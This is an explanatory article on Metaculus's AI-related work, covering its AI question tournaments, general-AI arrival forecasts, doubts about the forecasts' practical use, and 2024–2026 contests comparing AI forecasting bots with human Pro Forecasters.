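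Metaculus could have made a better case by recording what its clients and grantmakers planned to do before they saw a forecast, and what they did afterwards. Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be a more rigorous test. Until such evidence exists, the early grants are fairly easy to defend as cheap bets on a promising site. The later ones are much harder to justify, because Open Philanthropy paid for better decisions and has not publicly identified any that resulted from Metaculus.

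## Metaculus's work on AI: people forecasting AI, and AI forecasting the world

The private AI site that Habryka mentioned in 2019 seems to have opened under the name Metaculus AI. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber worked with its users on a dictionary that gives AI terms fixed meanings. People can disagree, for example, about whether a program learned a game "from scratch", so a question that uses the phrase may have no clear answer. Lagerros and Goldhaber say the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, paid for the dictionary.

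*AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Terraform (apparently Lagerros's name on the forum) and Goldhaber, presented the dictionary, a database of 76 questions about AI progress, and a council of AI researchers whose expertise would allow questions that need technical judgement. All three help people write better questions about AI. It is unclear how long the private site stayed open, or whether anyone used its forecasts to make a decision.

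### The Forecasting AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger, public project from Metaculus, a set of AI forecasts that became a tournament called Forecasting AI Progress. Open Philanthropy also gave Hypermind, another forecasting company, a $121,124 contract to collaborate on it. The questions covered computer hardware, performance on benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial effects.

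The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Hypermind put the same questions to a second crowd in parallel. If Metaculus's $100,000 contract from July 2019 was for this tournament, the Metaculus and Hypermind contracts together cost Open Philanthropy about $2,000 per question.

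Metaculus's *Forecasting AI Progress* offered $50,000 in prizes over three rounds, and there was also an essay contest. Metaculus wanted to collect a large set of forecasts, use it to train models to combine forecasts well, and then build "a highly accurate map of the future of AI".

Forecasts on long-range questions are hard to reward, since few people will work carefully now for a prize they might collect in six years. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) explains that some questions, most with horizons of more than two years, would resolve only after the tournament had been judged and the prizes paid. Metaculus announced a Dreyfus Prize along with these questions.

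The same delay makes the tournament's accuracy hard to judge. When Prieto finished his review for Open Philanthropy in June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. The other 42 were presumably mostly long-range, so accuracy figures from that point measure forecasts a year or two ahead more than forecasts about the distant future of AI.

### When general AI will arrive

Metaculus's best-known AI forecasts are predictions of dates. *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened on 23 August 2020 and has attracted about 1,900 forecasters. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send it text, images and audio. It must also answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. The developer must also announce the system publicly.

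The community date has moved back and forth over the past two years. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, saved the two copies from early 2026.

| When | Community date for general AI |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| By October 2026 | 8 November 2030 |

Someone planning around this date would have expected to have about five years left in February 2025, seven a year later, and four by October 2026. The range around the latest date is also wide, with Metaculus giving the middle half of the forecast as March 2028 to October 2036.

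A second question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about a weaker form of general AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the criteria include solving the maths section of a US college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system has to do all the tasks and be able to explain how it works. The Metaculus community date moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Around December 2024, it was 11 December 2026. January 2026 passed without such a system, and the community date is now 3 September 2027.

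Part of that delay may come from the criteria. The question can resolve only if somebody shows one system passing every test, and a developer with a very capable model may not bother to test it on an old video game. Forecasters are therefore predicting when someone will meet a particular list of conditions, which could be well after AI has started to change the economy.

### Whether anyone could use the forecasts

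Eli Lifland, who had been forecasting on Metaculus since March 2020, doubted that the tournament's forecasts would affect important decisions. He thought a crowd forecast could affect a decision only if someone wrote a question that mattered to it, the forecast was accurate and trustworthy enough, and the decision-makers were willing to use it. He was sceptical that unwillingness was the main obstacle, because he had seen organisations that wanted to use crowd forecasts but did not get useful ones.

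Lifland's main AI example was the tournament's longest-range round on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, and most questions had few or no comments. Most of the skill seemed to him to lie in extending a past trend and drawing a probability distribution around it. He would not have relied heavily on the results for an important decision. He also thought the community had not changed its forecast enough on another question after AI systems achieved record scores.

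When Metaculus began requiring three comments, people mostly wrote very short ones. Lifland understood their reluctance, since whenever he explained his reasoning, the community moved towards his forecast and he lost his advantage. In 2019, Aguirre had wanted to give users incentives to share information, but prize money gave them more reason to withhold it.

Lifland suggested looking for events in the next year or two that someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 would predict differently from someone who expects it after 2100. The outcomes would show whose view of AI was more accurate so far, and a funder or researcher could act on that. A date for general AI doesn't help in the same way, because forecasters can agree on the date for very different reasons.

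One reader replied that he got more satisfaction from upvotes on his comments than from his ranking. As an easy remedy for the silence, he suggested that Metaculus notify people of upvotes and show them a total.

Lifland listed some possible successes, all about COVID-19. The local government in El Paso, Texas, reportedly found Metaculus's forecasts useful, and a Metaculus tournament supported decisions at the Virginia Department of Health. These are better evidence of practical value than anything from the AI tournament. A health department can use a forecast of cases to make imminent decisions about how many beds or vaccine doses it needs, while few AI questions have such an obvious user.

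### Bots against Pro Forecasters

In 2024 Metaculus began to test AI systems as forecasters. Metaculus's *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3* announced four quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes, and OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits to people building bots. Metaculus thought AI was catching up with people but did not know how fast. In February 2026 Metaculus moved the series and renamed it FutureEval.

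All the questions are about events that haven't happened yet. This matters because an AI system tested on past events may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them in a search. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March.

The spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus then formed a team of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams (Metaculus describes the method in its spring analysis).

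With only two sides, the peer score reduces to:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*b* / *p*)

Here *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 means the Pros gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did (e^0.20 ≈ 1.22), for example 61% when the bots gave it 50%. The last column below applies the same conversion to each season's average.

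| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Extra probability from the Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 19% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 | 0.3% |

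The bots made no clear progress against the Pros in the first four seasons, then almost caught up between mid-2025 and early 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The result gives almost no reason to think that the Pros were better.

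It doesn't prove that the teams were equal either, as Metaculus had cautioned after the spring tournament. The spring interval ranges from the Pros giving the actual outcome about 5% more probability than the bots did to the bots giving it about 2% more than the Pros did. The data are consistent with a small lead for either side, but not with one as large as the lead in 2025.

In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot that season, even though the teams were nearly level. Combining forecasts probably helped the bots more because they had more individual mistakes to cancel out. By summer only four Pros finished above every bot.

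The top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team in summer, better than the −12.08 scored by all 274 together. If weak bots make the same mistake, they can outvote strong ones.

Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give different AI models the same simple instructions. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model has to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. One of these bots won in the first quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten, so the extra software that other people build around the models now seems to matter. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that this software helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. One bot maker lost about $500 in prize money because of a bug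 in how their bot handled a rare type of question.

### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

AI won a more striking victory in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. AI systems then took first and second place, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

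The Cup ranks individuals who choose to enter, using about fifty questions, while FutureEval compares two selected teams that answer the same questions. Luck also matters more when people look only at the winners of a large contest. On 20 August, five of the top ten in the summer Cup were bots. If those ten had been equally skilled, bots would still have taken both top places about 22% of the time.

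Speed may have helped the bots too. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) described how Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He works with Preseen, but he called the Cup results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. They do show that a bot can beat strong human forecasters over a season. The summer FutureEval results are better evidence on whether the best bots beat the best people, but they are too close to settle the question.

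Evidence from outside Metaculus is similar but disputed. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a rough tie between the two on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the leading systems might be partly repackaging market prices, and that many of the questions could be answered from sports or climate data. It also objected that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. FutureEval avoids that last problem because the Pros make new forecasts each season.

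### What is left for human forecasters

Alexander thinks cheap forecasts will matter even if bots never get better than the best people. He paid $8 to ask one AI forecaster whether the US would halve its rate of colds by 2040, and after five minutes it gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Many more people might spend $8 on such a question than would hire a team of experts for weeks to answer it.

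By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. He contrasted this with prediction markets and Metaculus, which cover only a small selection of questions of general interest. If he is right, Metaculus's crowd will be less useful to someone who just wants a probability, but people will still need clear questions, trusted resolutions and public scores to decide which AI forecaster to believe. In July he had made a similar argument for prediction markets, which he expected to remain useful for settling disagreements between AI systems. Bots could also forecast the questions that Metaculus users rarely visit.

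Metaculus has interpreted its results more cautiously, saying that the gap has shrunk a lot but that it cannot yet call the contest a tie. It still runs both kinds of contest. In the fall 2026 Cup, the community is competing against a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, and Metaculus will add $2,500 to the prizes if the community wins.

The new forecasters look weakest on AI itself. Alexander wrote that the best people and the best bots had both underestimated AI progress every year. His example was that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are famous mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes.

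Even accurate forecasts might not change many decisions. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a goal his movement was putting a lot of money and effort into. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He admitted that this worried him, but decided the question was probably outside what they were good at and did not give up on the treaty.
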